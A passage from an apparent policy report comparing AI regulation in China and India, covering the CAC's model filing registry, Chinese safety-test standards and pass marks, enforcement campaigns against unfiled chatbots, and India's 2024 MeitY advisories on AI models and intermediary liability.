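The estimates in months come from Qian, in *China’s AI Landscape*, a study of the registry's records, and individual cases vary a good deal.

One product can need both algorithm filing and generative AI filing because the two procedures examine different things. Yin and colleagues describe a product that combines a text generator with search and ranking algorithms. The search and ranking algorithms need algorithm filing, and the generator needs generative AI filing. A chatbot without search or ranking may also need both, because question-and-answer software counts as deep synthesis and the deep synthesis provisions have their own filing duty. According to Bit Wise, Baidu has two entries in the algorithm registry for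 its chatbot model, ERNIE. It filed as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and as a technical supporter for the products it sells to businesses.

Whether a company must file in full or only register depends on whether it changes the model's weights. According to Sabio, a company that writes prompts on top of a filed model, or connects it to a library of documents, can usually register, while one that fine-tunes the model, and so changes its weights, probably has to file in full. An application that calls a foreign model that hasn't been filed in China ordinarily can't register. The CAC's decision on one model therefore determines whether thousands of smaller companies can easily build on it. Foreign companies can complete the filing. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven on-device services had done so, including Apple Intelligence.

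Registration also produces a record that Indonesia's form does not. In its notices, the CAC tells operators of live applications to display, prominently or on the product's details page, the name and filing number of the filed model they use. A user or inspector can then trace an app to its model, provided the operator has told the truth.

### What the phrase on public opinion leaves out

A chatbot does not fit easily under the 2018 definition. Unlike with a forum or live stream, people use it alone and nobody else reads the conversation. The CAC could rely on the broader wording about inciting the public to act, since a persuasive chatbot with millions of users might do that, but in practice it seems to have skipped this argument. Bit Wise found that the heavier filing generally applies to all public-facing generative AI, and cites anecdotal reports that the authorities have in some cases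 included products meant only for business customers.

This broad reading of "public opinion properties" makes part of Article 17 redundant. The Interim Measures cover every generative AI service offered to the mainland public, but Article 17 requires filing only for those with public opinion properties. The drafters must therefore have expected some public services to be exempt from filing, perhaps including an image tool for cleaning up product photographs. Few such services can count on the exemption now.

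The phrase leaves out much more at the other end, because it concerns a service's audience. Yin and colleagues list extensive disclosures in the dual filing, from risk management to robustness and cybersecurity, but companies must make them only for systems that face the public. The hypothetical developer would file for its chatbot and its API, but it could use a far more capable model internally to write software or design experiments without filing, because the Interim Measures exempt research and use that never reach the public. Qian points out that military systems and products sold only overseas also fall outside the registry.

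### The numbers

The CAC and its local offices announce new filings every few months. The table's 2023 figure comes from a CAC report quoted in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). The 2024 totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024), the 2025 totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the June 2026 totals from a report by the business news outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The last row comes from the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

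| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 238 services in all of 2024 and 133 in September and October 2026 alone. Registrations have recently outpaced filings, with local offices registering 357 applications between the end of June and the end of October 2026 while the CAC accepted 257 filings. One likely reason is that newcomers can now choose among many filed models and have less need for their own. The CAC also targeted missing filings and registrations in a nationwide campaign in 2026, so some of the new entries may be older apps that should have been filed or registered earlier.

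These totals cover only companies whose applications succeeded. The CAC does not publish how many applications it has sent back or how many companies gave up.

### Who files

Qian analysed more than 6,000 records dating up to November 2025. Most must be for deep synthesis algorithms, since the lists of generative AI services and applications together held fewer than 1,200 entries at the end of 2025.

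Private companies have dominated both the development and deployment of models since 2023. They include large technology companies, the education company TAL, and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. State bodies play a smaller part and tend to build for narrow purposes. China Telecom had five models on the list and China Mobile had three. Tongji University had filed one for civil engineering, and public hospitals had five medical assistants between them. Qian concludes that Chinese AI is less centrally directed than people who speak of a national race suggest.

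The records support that conclusion for consumer products, but they are weaker evidence about Chinese AI as a whole because the registry omits the areas where the state might matter most, such as military research and government bodies' internal systems.

Five places (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for over 80 per cent of the models built and deployed. Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 per cent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Talent, money and subsidies explain part of this concentration. Dozens of cities in these regions pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (roughly 70,000 to 700,000 dollars) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023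 and 2025. Local governments cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation, so some filings may exist largely because a district paid for them.

A filing also reveals little about which model a service is running today. Qian found that the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 appear as a single entry called DeepSeek. The 2022 provisions require providers to report changes to filed information within ten working days, and Sabio advises companies to reassess the model after any material update. But the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 recorded a change to only one of more than 1,200 services. Chinese developers surely updated more models than that in two months. Either they don't regard a new version as a change to the filed information, or the CAC handles updates without announcing them. The Indonesian rule on reporting changes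 has the same weakness, although a Chinese provider must describe its model at least once.

### Companions

In 2026 the CAC and four other departments applied algorithm filing to AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to offer continuing emotional interaction. Their interim measures on human-like interactive services, in force since 15 July, provide for both security assessment and algorithm filing, according to Guo (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, a report carried by the state news agency Xinhua.

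The measures set user thresholds for the assessment. A provider with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 monthly active users, must send a report to the provincial cyberspace office, according to Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*. There are other triggers, but a company can check these two against its own records, which it can't do with "social mobilization". The 2018 rules already required a new assessment when a marked rise in users changed a service's influence on public opinion, but they gave no figure. The CAC's lists showed one newly filed companion service in September and October. Older companion apps may well have been listed as ordinary chatbots.

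### Notification or licence

Scholars disagree on whether these requirements amount to a notification or a licence, and Bit Wise presents two of their views. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI firms are "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launching. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who had studied the algorithm registry with Du, wrote that regulators came to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that the model was safe.

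The wording of the law favours Zhang. Under the 2022 provisions, the authorities can reject a filing only if documents are missing, and providers file after the service is running. Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals separately with services that need an "administrative permit" under other laws, so the drafters did not consider filing to be one. The CAC also has a reason to keep calling the process "filing", because China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 does not let ministries create new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are such rules.

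The process companies go through supports Sheehan's view. Officials test the model before its public release, and a provider that doesn't satisfy them gets no filing number. The deep synthesis provisions require app stores to check filings and to refuse or remove services that break the rules, so an app without a number can be kept from users even if no official intervenes.

The best argument on Zhang's side is that nobody formally fails. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again, and the CAC has by now accepted more than 1,200 services. But a driving licence is still a form of permission even though learners can retake the test, and a state that grants permission generously is still granting it. The acceptance figures would be stronger evidence if the CAC also published refusals. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45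 per cent of China's 305 models had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public.

For public chatbots, the generative AI filing works as a licence, while the algorithm filing is still close to a notification, as its name suggests. Zhang's description may have been more accurate when lawyers first saw the procedure, since Bit Wise's sources stressed that it kept changing. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and cut companies' costs. Filings have been accepted faster since then, which suggests that some of this happened.

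Companies would have more procedural protection if the CAC called the generative AI filing a licence. Applicants for a commercial website licence are entitled to a processing deadline and to reasons for a refusal, as are companies that file algorithms under the 2022 provisions. Sabio finds no guaranteed processing time for the generative AI filing, and if officials tell a company to tune its model again, the company has no refusal that it could easily challenge.

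## China: what a filed service is tested for, and what happens to unfiled ones

The safety assessment that a company submits with a generative AI filing consists largely of counts of illegal items in a sample of its training data, bad answers in a sample of the model's output, and questions the model refuses. Each count has a pass mark. The Interim Measures, which Bit Wise calls "relatively abstract" in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, contain none of these pass marks.

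The figures come from two technical documents. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Usually called TC260-003, it told companies to follow its assessment method when they file and to submit the resulting report. The second is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps almost all of the first document's figures. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But its introduction lists filing as one of its uses, and a company that wants a filing number has little reason to use a different standard.

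### Thirty-one risks

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Fewest questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, spreading harmful falsehoods | 50 |
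| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, using a person's likeness, breaching privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers that do not help the user | 20 |

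The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them in the first two groups, and the company decides how to spread the other 870. Regulators in most countries would recognise much of the list. The first group is the distinctively Chinese one, and its boundaries are unclear because almost any criticism of the government could count as harming the national image. Each of the first four groups also ends with a catch-all entry. The list covers the content of a model's output but not what the model can do, such as break into computer networks.

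### Checks on training data

Before collecting training data from a website or a data supplier, the company inspects a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. It takes another sample after collection and may not train on the material if that sample exceeds the same limit. Any of the 29 risks in the first four groups counts towards the limit, including subversion and defamation.

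The company then filters the data it has kept, and an assessor samples the result. People check at least 4,000 items, and 96 per cent of them must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must be clean. The national standard applies both checks separately to text, images, audio and video.

The rules on personal information are much stricter on paper than those on illegal or unhealthy content. Under the national standard, an assessor checks at least 4,000 random items, and every item that contains personal information needs either the person's consent or another legal basis. A company may train on data in which 160 of 4,000 sampled items are illegal or unhealthy, but it fails if a single item contains someone's details without a legal basis. Text collected from the web includes many names of people who were never asked for consent, so companies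 must be relying heavily on the other legal grounds, or officials are not enforcing the rule as written. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are, given how intensely Chinese developers compete and how often they release new models.

Foreign data is allowed if the company combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither TC260-003 nor the national standard gives a ratio. TC260-003 also barred material that the authorities block under China's cybersecurity rules, while the national standard has no such clause.

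### A worked example

The company writes three sets of questions to test the model itself: the bank of 2,000 on the 31 risks, at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of any risk | 101 bad answers |
| Answers on the 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of any risk | 101 bad answers |
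| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 16 answers |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 16 refusals |

The hypothetical developer from earlier sections puts its chatbot through these tests. Its staff read 1,000 answers and find 96 bad ones, so the chatbot passes with a rate of 90.4 per cent. The software flags 88 bad answers in its own sample, which is also a pass. The chatbot answers 9 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and its refusal rate of 97 per cent is high enough. But it also refuses 22 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7.3 per cent, which is too many. Under the national standard, one missed mark makes the whole output test non-compliant.

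The developer now trains the model to refuse less. On the next run it refuses only 11 of the 300 questions it should answer, but it also answers some risky questions it used to decline, and the staff count 104 bad answers in 1,000. With 89.6 per cent of its answers acceptable, it fails the test it passed before.

The assessment is hard because it limits refusals. A refusal presumably contains none of the 31 risks, so a chatbot that declined every question would score 100 per cent on the first three tests and fail only the fourth.

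A sample of 1,000 separates good models from bad ones fairly well. A model whose true rate of bad answers is 8 per cent will fail about one time in a hundred, and one whose true rate is 12 per cent will pass about three times in a hundred. But neither document limits how often a company may repeat the test.

The pass mark, which allows a hundred bad answers in a thousand, is stricter than it may look, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the mark applies to what the model produces before any filtering. Companies also screen what users type, using keywords and software, and must warn users that anyone who keeps entering banned material will be suspended. TC260-003 set the limit at three such entries in a row or five in a day, while the national standard lets the company choose the number.

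### From self-assessment to filing number

Under TC260-003, a company may assess itself or hire an outside firm. If it assesses itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part of the assessment sign the report. One person can sign in two of these roles. The company marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. An unmet provision does not necessarily lead to rejection, because the company can show that another measure works equally well or describe how it plans to comply. The overall verdict is then that the company "partially" meets the requirements, and officials decide whether that is enough.

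Once the provincial office has the papers, officials test the model through the company's test accounts. Neither technical document specifies how many questions they must ask or what score the model needs. A model can therefore pass all the company's own tests and still be sent back over its answers to questions the company has never seen. The officials' test is probably harder than the company's, and outsiders cannot check how consistently provinces grade it.

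Qian found that new model filings surged about six months after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and that applications built on existing models surged after about three months. Officials review a model only after the developer finishes it, so companies that rushed to answer R1 spent part of that time waiting for review.

Companies would find the delay intolerable if each new version needed a fresh review. Both documents require only that the company reassess the model in-house after an "important" update, a term they do not define. An assessor applying the national standard checks that a record of the reassessment exists. Since the registry lists model families rather than versions, the official tests generally cover only the first version, and after that the regulator depends largely on the company's own assessments.

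### Apple's removals and the first penalties

Chinese authorities began acting against unfiled chatbots, partly through app stores, before the filing procedure for generative AI existed. On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese App Store. According to Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*, they included ChatGAi Plus, then ninth among paid apps. Apple also removed Spark, the chatbot of the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek, but the app returned the next morning after what iFlytek described as an update.

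Apple told developers that their apps contained content illegal in China and, according to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023), that it was removing them "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". Published accounts do not make clear whether officials had named particular apps. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, quote a longer passage in which Apple told a developer that the app was related to ChatGPT and lacked required permits, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The CAC runs the algorithm filing, so the ministry's permit was probably the older licence for commercial websites. Small developers thus lost their apps under a mix of old and new rules that Apple did not explain clearly.

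Digital Watch's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access* reports that the CAC publicly named agents who offered access to ChatGPT and that local authorities penalised several operators of websites that resold it. In Chongqing, regulators penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.

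Officials have good reason to cite the Cybersecurity Law as well, because the Interim Measures are weak on penalties. According to PwC China's commentary on the Interim Measures (2023), the drafters removed fines and the power to permanently end a service from Article 21. Where no other law covers a breach, officials first order the provider to correct it, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. An owner who promptly takes down an unfiled chatbot may face no further penalty under the Measures.

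### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC has since relied on months-long campaigns in which local offices and platforms search for violations. The first campaign on AI misuse began on 30 April 2025 and was to run for three months, according to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*. In Shanghai, its targets included unregistered AI services, apps that "undress" people in photographs, and tools that clone faces or voices without permission (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025). The second campaign, which began in April 2026, put missing filings and registrations first among its targets, and the CAC opened a special channel for the public to report violations.

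| Stage | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised | AI products or sites dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 | over 3,500 |
| 2026, first stage | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 |
| 2026, reported in September | over 5.6 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 |

The 2025 row comes from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), the next from the CAC's report of July 2026, and the last from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The September figures must cover only the later stage, since two of them are lower than July's. That stage focused on false information, impersonation and harm to minors, which would explain why it reached more accounts and fewer products.

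These counts do not show how many services the authorities punished for being unfiled, because the CAC does not separate AI products that lacked a filing from those that produced banned content. "AI products" also covers apps, websites, mini-programs inside other apps, and individual AI agents. Offices may also count differently. By 12 June 2025 Shanghai had reported more than 820,000 removed posts and about 2,700 agents taken down, which would be most of the national total published less than two weeks later. The fourfold rise in products between the two first stages is still probably real, because missing filings were the first target in 2026 and the CAC had by then given small developers a simpler way to register.

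The cases officials publicise are often about content. In December 2025, the authorities in Rongchang, a district of Chongqing, penalised an AI platform whose chat function had generated prohibited material, saying it lacked the required security and moderation systems (MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025)). A small operator whose only fault is a missing filing seems more likely to lose its app than to be publicly reprimanded.

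### Numbers on display

The duty to display the model's name and number makes missing filings easier to spot. A filed service has a filing number, and a registered application has what the CAC's November notice calls an online number. Anyone who opens the app, including app store staff, can look for the number. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a check on generative AI filings to its app store review. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo also began to recheck apps already listed in their stores.

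The notice requires services to disclose which underlying model they use, whereas the national standard makes this disclosure optional, and a service cannot fail an assessment over it. The CAC also turned a recommendation into an instruction when it built the filing procedure. A dishonest operator could still copy another company's filing number.

### Foreign companies and Chinese models

A foreign company that wants to offer a chatbot in China can either file its own model or build on a Chinese partner's filed one. TC260-003 explicitly required anyone building a service on a third party's model to use a filed one. The national standard omits this requirement, but the lighter registration still depends on a filed model.

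The second route is much easier, mainly because the partner has already done the training data work for its own model. A company can retrain a model to answer differently about Chinese politics, but it can't go back and sample sources it used years ago, or replace them without building a new model. A developer that trained on the open web would have to show that no source exceeded the 5 per cent limit in a category that includes harm to China's national image. It would also have to open its data records to a Chinese assessor or official.

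Calling a well-known American model is not a practical alternative, because it would need a filing and, as Digital Watch reports, OpenAI has restricted access to its API from mainland China. The resellers whom Chinese officials penalised were therefore working around both the Chinese government and OpenAI.

Filing directly makes more sense for a company whose product has the model inside it, and Apple Intelligence took this route. The national standard has special rules for models that run on a phone or other device. The device must screen the model's output with a keyword filter, even offline, keep safety logs that it can upload or export, and fetch new keyword lists when it connects.

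### What the tests achieve

The assessment forces companies to build and maintain a system of control, because a company cannot complete the report by merely declaring its chatbot safe. It needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it should update every week, and question banks, which it should update every month. It also needs staff to monitor the service, and more of them as the service grows.

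The assessment is much weaker as an exam because the company writes the questions, decides what counts as a bad answer and marks the results. The national standard also encourages companies to build a bank of questions that provoke risky output and train the model on them. The standard doesn't require companies to keep that bank separate from the one used in the assessment, so a high score may show only that the model has learned the questions. The official tests correct for this, but only for the version that officials see.

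The tests also shape how Chinese chatbots censor. The set of questions that a model should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and the answers must not harm the national image. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would exceed the limit on refusals, so the developer has to train it to give an acceptable account. The developer can still put the most sensitive questions in the set to be refused and choose harmless history questions for the set to be answered. Counting refusals alone would miss much of this censorship, including slanted answers that users may not notice.

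Filing also does not guarantee how a service will behave afterwards. In September 2026 the CAC reported that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output during the campaign. These are among the country's best-resourced chatbots, but the regulator evidently still saw room for improvement.

Supporters can also argue that, however good the tests are, filing helps officials learn how the technology works. Staff who handle hundreds of assessments a year see how companies collect data, where filters fail and which fixes are realistic. This matters because, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues, Xi Jinping and other top leaders have not been the key players in shaping China's AI rules. If lower-level officials and specialists do much of that work, they will use what they learn when they write the next rule.

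There is some evidence that officials have learned more about the technology since ByteDance's staff reportedly had to explain it to them in metaphors. By 2026 Zhejiang's cyberspace office was ordering companies to improve how their filters judge meaning and to run frequent regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The national standard also covers problems that TC260-003 did not, such as hidden backdoors in models and the safety of models that run on phones.

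But the companies may deserve much of the credit. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped to draft the national standard, alongside universities and state laboratories. The companies' engineers already knew about backdoors. Officials may have learned from them or simply adopted what they proposed, and the published text looks the same either way. What officials learn from filings also depends on what companies have to submit, so they probably know far more about filtering political content than about the models that companies keep for internal use.

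## India: the 2024 advisories and the rules that followed

India's technology ministry, MeitY, tried to require permission for AI models in a two-page advisory dated 1 March 2024 and dropped the requirement two weeks later, whereas China built up its review of chatbots gradually. MeitY issued the advisory under India's rules for intermediaries, and its main sanction was the loss of safe harbour. It was and remains doubtful whether a company whose model writes its own answers has safe harbour in the first place.

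### Section 79 and the 2021 Rules

Under the Information Technology Act 2000, an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides any service concerning that record. According to *Analysis* (Tripathy, 2024), a lawyer's commentary on the 2024 advisories, the definition expressly includes web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes.

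Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) summarises the conditions for safe harbour under section 79 of the Act. The intermediary must not initiate the transmission of a message, select the recipient or modify the information. It must exercise due diligence and follow the government's rules. It also loses protection if it helps someone commit an unlawful act, or if it leaves unlawful material up after a court order or government notice.

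The due diligence duties are in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, usually called the IT Rules. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven types of prohibited content, including obscenity, impersonation and misinformation. An intermediary must tell users not to share such content and make reasonable efforts to stop them from doing so. Social media services with at least five million registered users in India are "significant social media intermediaries" and have extra duties, such as helping the police, in serious cases, to identify who first sent a message.

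The government makes such rules under section 87 of the Act and must lay them before Parliament, but it can issue an advisory without doing so.

### The deepfake advisories of 2023

The ministry first used advisories against AI content in November 2023, when it told the largest social media platforms to remove deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected. On 26 December it sent nine directions to all intermediaries. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for electronics and information technology, listed them in a reply to Parliament (MeitY, *Issue of Deepfakes in India*, 2024). Intermediaries had to identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, let users easily report violations in the app, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. In the last direction, the ministry warned that intermediaries that did not comply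 would lose their protection under section 79.

Most of this restated the IT Rules. The Rules already required platforms to remove artificially morphed images of a person within 24 hours of that person's complaint, and the reply described deepfakes as "another form of misinformation powered by AI". But some directions went further. The Rules required platforms to remind users of the prohibitions at least once a year, while the December letter called for a reminder at every login.

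The 2023 advisories fitted the law reasonably well because they dealt with deepfakes that people upload to platforms. A platform that hosts a fake video is carrying someone else's content, whatever software produced it.

### The letter of 1 March 2024

The next advisory came after a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Chandrasekhar said the chatbot's response directly violated the intermediary rules and criminal law. A national election was weeks away, and the Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, described the advisory as part of a wider increase in scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the vote.

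MeitY addressed the full text, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), to "all intermediaries / platforms". The ministry first told them to ensure that AI models on their systems did not permit users to share content that Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits. This clause stays close to the Rules, which restrict what users post, so it would not have covered the answer about Modi, where the user had only asked a question.

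Another clause barred the recipients' systems from permitting "any bias or discrimination" or threatening the integrity of elections, including through AI. Rule 3(1)(b) does not list bias or discrimination among the content it prohibits, and the ministry did not define either term. No developer could promise that its model was free of bias. Tripathy points out that many Indian languages give nouns a grammatical gender, so a model can produce gendered output where a user expects neutral wording, and that some biases appear only once people use a model in a particular setting.

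The most controversial clause required the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before anyone made an "under-testing / unreliable" model available to users on the Indian internet. The company also had to label the output as possibly fallible, and could use a "consent popup" to tell users so. Because all language models make mistakes, every one of them was arguably unreliable, and a company that labelled its chatbot as fallible would have been conceding that it needed permission.

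Recipients also had to state in their terms of service that users could lose their accounts or be punished for dealing in unlawful content.

The ministry then addressed synthetic media, advising that any intermediary whose software let people create or alter text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake should label the result or embed a permanent identifier in it. The identifier was meant to trace the item to the service that produced it, the user, and the "creator or first originator". This is technically difficult, especially for text, because a reader can copy the words without the metadata.

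The ministry warned of prosecution under the Act and the criminal code, and asked all intermediaries to report within 15 days on the action they had taken.

### Two weeks in March

Developers objected at once. IPRMENTLAW (2024), an Indian site on media law, reported that Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Start-up founders complained that only giant corporations could manage the extra testing and the wait for government approval.

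On 4 March, three days after the letter, Chandrasekhar posted on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. In a second post that day, he said that companies deploying under-tested AI could protect themselves from liability by seeking permission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, his senior colleague in the cabinet, said that the advisory was aimed at social media companies and was not binding.

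These statements made the scope harder to work out. Neither the Act nor the Rules define a "platform" or a "start-up", and a start-up can have millions of users. If the ministers meant significant social media intermediaries, the advisory covered Google, which owns YouTube, but probably not a company that offered only a chatbot. The Rules define a social media intermediary as a service that mainly lets users interact with one another. On that reading, a company needed permission for an unreliable model only if it also ran a large social network.

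Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, compared the episode to a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015 and withdrew within a month, blaming a junior official for the drafting. This time, he wrote, the government was "bullish rather than contrite". The ministry still dropped the permission requirement in a replacement advisory on 15 March, one day before the recipients' reports were due.

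| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Required | Dropped |
| Report to the ministry within 15 days | Requested | Dropped |
| Label on fallibility, with a pop-up or similar notice | Required alongside permission | Kept as a condition of offering such models |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks Rule 3(1)(b) or the Act | Widened to content that breaks any law in force |
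| Bias, discrimination and elections | Must not permit them or threaten the vote | Kept unchanged |
| Telling users the consequences of unlawful content | Required | Kept |
| Marking of synthetic media | Must identify the service, the user and the first originator | Kept, and extended to whoever later alters the item |
| Recipients | All intermediaries and platforms | The same; the exemption for start-ups does not appear |

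This comparison draws on two law firms' accounts, JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) and AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Public debate focused on the requirement to get government permission, which the ministry dropped along with the requirement to submit a report. It also widened two other clauses, which attracted less attention. Neither version defined "unreliable", so companies still had to decide whether the word applied to their models.

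The replacement also left unclear who had to follow it. Inc42, a news site covering Indian start-ups, described it as an advisory to the country's largest social media companies. AZB & Partners noted that the text omitted the ministers' clarifications and thought that all intermediaries should pay attention to the advisory.

### Could the ministry require permission by letter?

The ministry never set out its legal reasoning in full. The advisory and Chandrasekhar's posts suggest an argument along these lines:

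1. An intermediary keeps its protection for users' content only if it exercises due diligence.
2. Due diligence includes reasonable efforts to stop users from sharing prohibited content.
3. A company that offers the public an unreliable model makes it more likely that users will share such content.
4. The company must therefore have the government's permission before it offers the model.
5. If it goes ahead without permission, it loses its protection.

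The Act and the Rules support premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 is plausible, at least for image generators. Step 4 is the problem, because a duty to make reasonable efforts lets the company choose its methods, such as training the model to refuse, filtering the output or removing what users post. A requirement to get permission is a new duty, so the ministry needed a legal power to create it.

Tripathy argues that the Act contains no such power and that the clause was arguably an attempt to set up AI licensing without that power. Sinha adds that advisories have no statutory force and only explain existing provisions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also notes that advisories are not binding rules in Indian law but indicate the government's thinking.

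Chandrasekhar's second post contains the best defence of the clause. He argued that the advisory created no new duty, and that companies could already be prosecuted or lose safe harbour if their models caused harm, so they could seek permission as a kind of insurance. A company that had shown its model to the ministry could perhaps have cited this in court as evidence of diligence.

The defence does not match the letter, which said that deployment "must" have permission. Sinha also asked which provision allowed the government to protect a company that was breaking the law, and why start-ups should go without the insurance. Seeking permission was also difficult in practice because the ministry named no test, form or deadline for a decision, and India had no equivalent of China's technical standard.

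The government could also argue that the matter was urgent, because an election was close and the ministry expected its planned replacement for the Act, the Digital India Act, to take months more. ISAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, interpreted the reversal favourably, as an attempt to leave innovators free while setting broad guardrails. But the ministry knew of a sounder route, which was to amend the IT Rules through a change that would have gone before Parliament. According to AZB & Partners, Chandrasekhar had already suggested in January 2024 amending the rules to cover AI models if the new Act took too long.

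Lawyers disagreed about how far a company could ignore the 15 March version. AZB & Partners considered it a recommendation, issued under no particular provision of the Act. Tripathy agreed that it might not be binding by itself, but warned that much of it explained Rule 3, so a company that ignored it could breach the Rules. Her view is more useful to a company because it separates the clause on prohibited content, which was backed by a binding rule, from the clause on bias, which was not.

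### Is a chatbot provider an intermediary?

The Act raises two separate questions. The first is whether the company meets the definition of an intermediary and so owes the duties in the Rules. The second is whether section 79 protects it from liability for a particular piece of content.

The definition of "intermediary" is arguably broad enough to include chatbots. A user sends a prompt, which is an electronic record, and the company receives it, stores it and provides a service concerning it. The statute also lists search engines as intermediaries, and many chatbots search the web. Tripathy treats OpenAI as an intermediary because of ChatGPT, without arguing the point at length.

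The case against treating OpenAI as an intermediary is that an intermediary acts on behalf of another person. OpenAI stores a user's prompts on the user's behalf, but it is less natural to say that ChatGPT writes its answer on the user's behalf, particularly when the user did not know what the answer would be. The government can reply that the user asked for the answer, as a customer asks a print shop for a poster. That argument is stronger for an image that a user describes in detail than for an opinion about the prime minister.

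Even if the company is an intermediary, section 79 probably does not protect its chatbot's answers. The section protects intermediaries for third-party content that they have not modified, and a company whose model composed the answer can hardly meet that condition. So a chatbot provider may owe all the duties of an intermediary but get little of the protection meant to come with them, much as in Indonesia.

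The government has avoided saying whether chatbots are intermediaries. On 29 July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether they were, and whether the government would distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, replied that the Act is technology-neutral and that the answer depends on "the nature of the service provided" and its functions, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. The reply is legally correct, since one app can search, store and compose, but it gave companies no way to tell which of those functions would determine an app's status.

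### What the threat was worth

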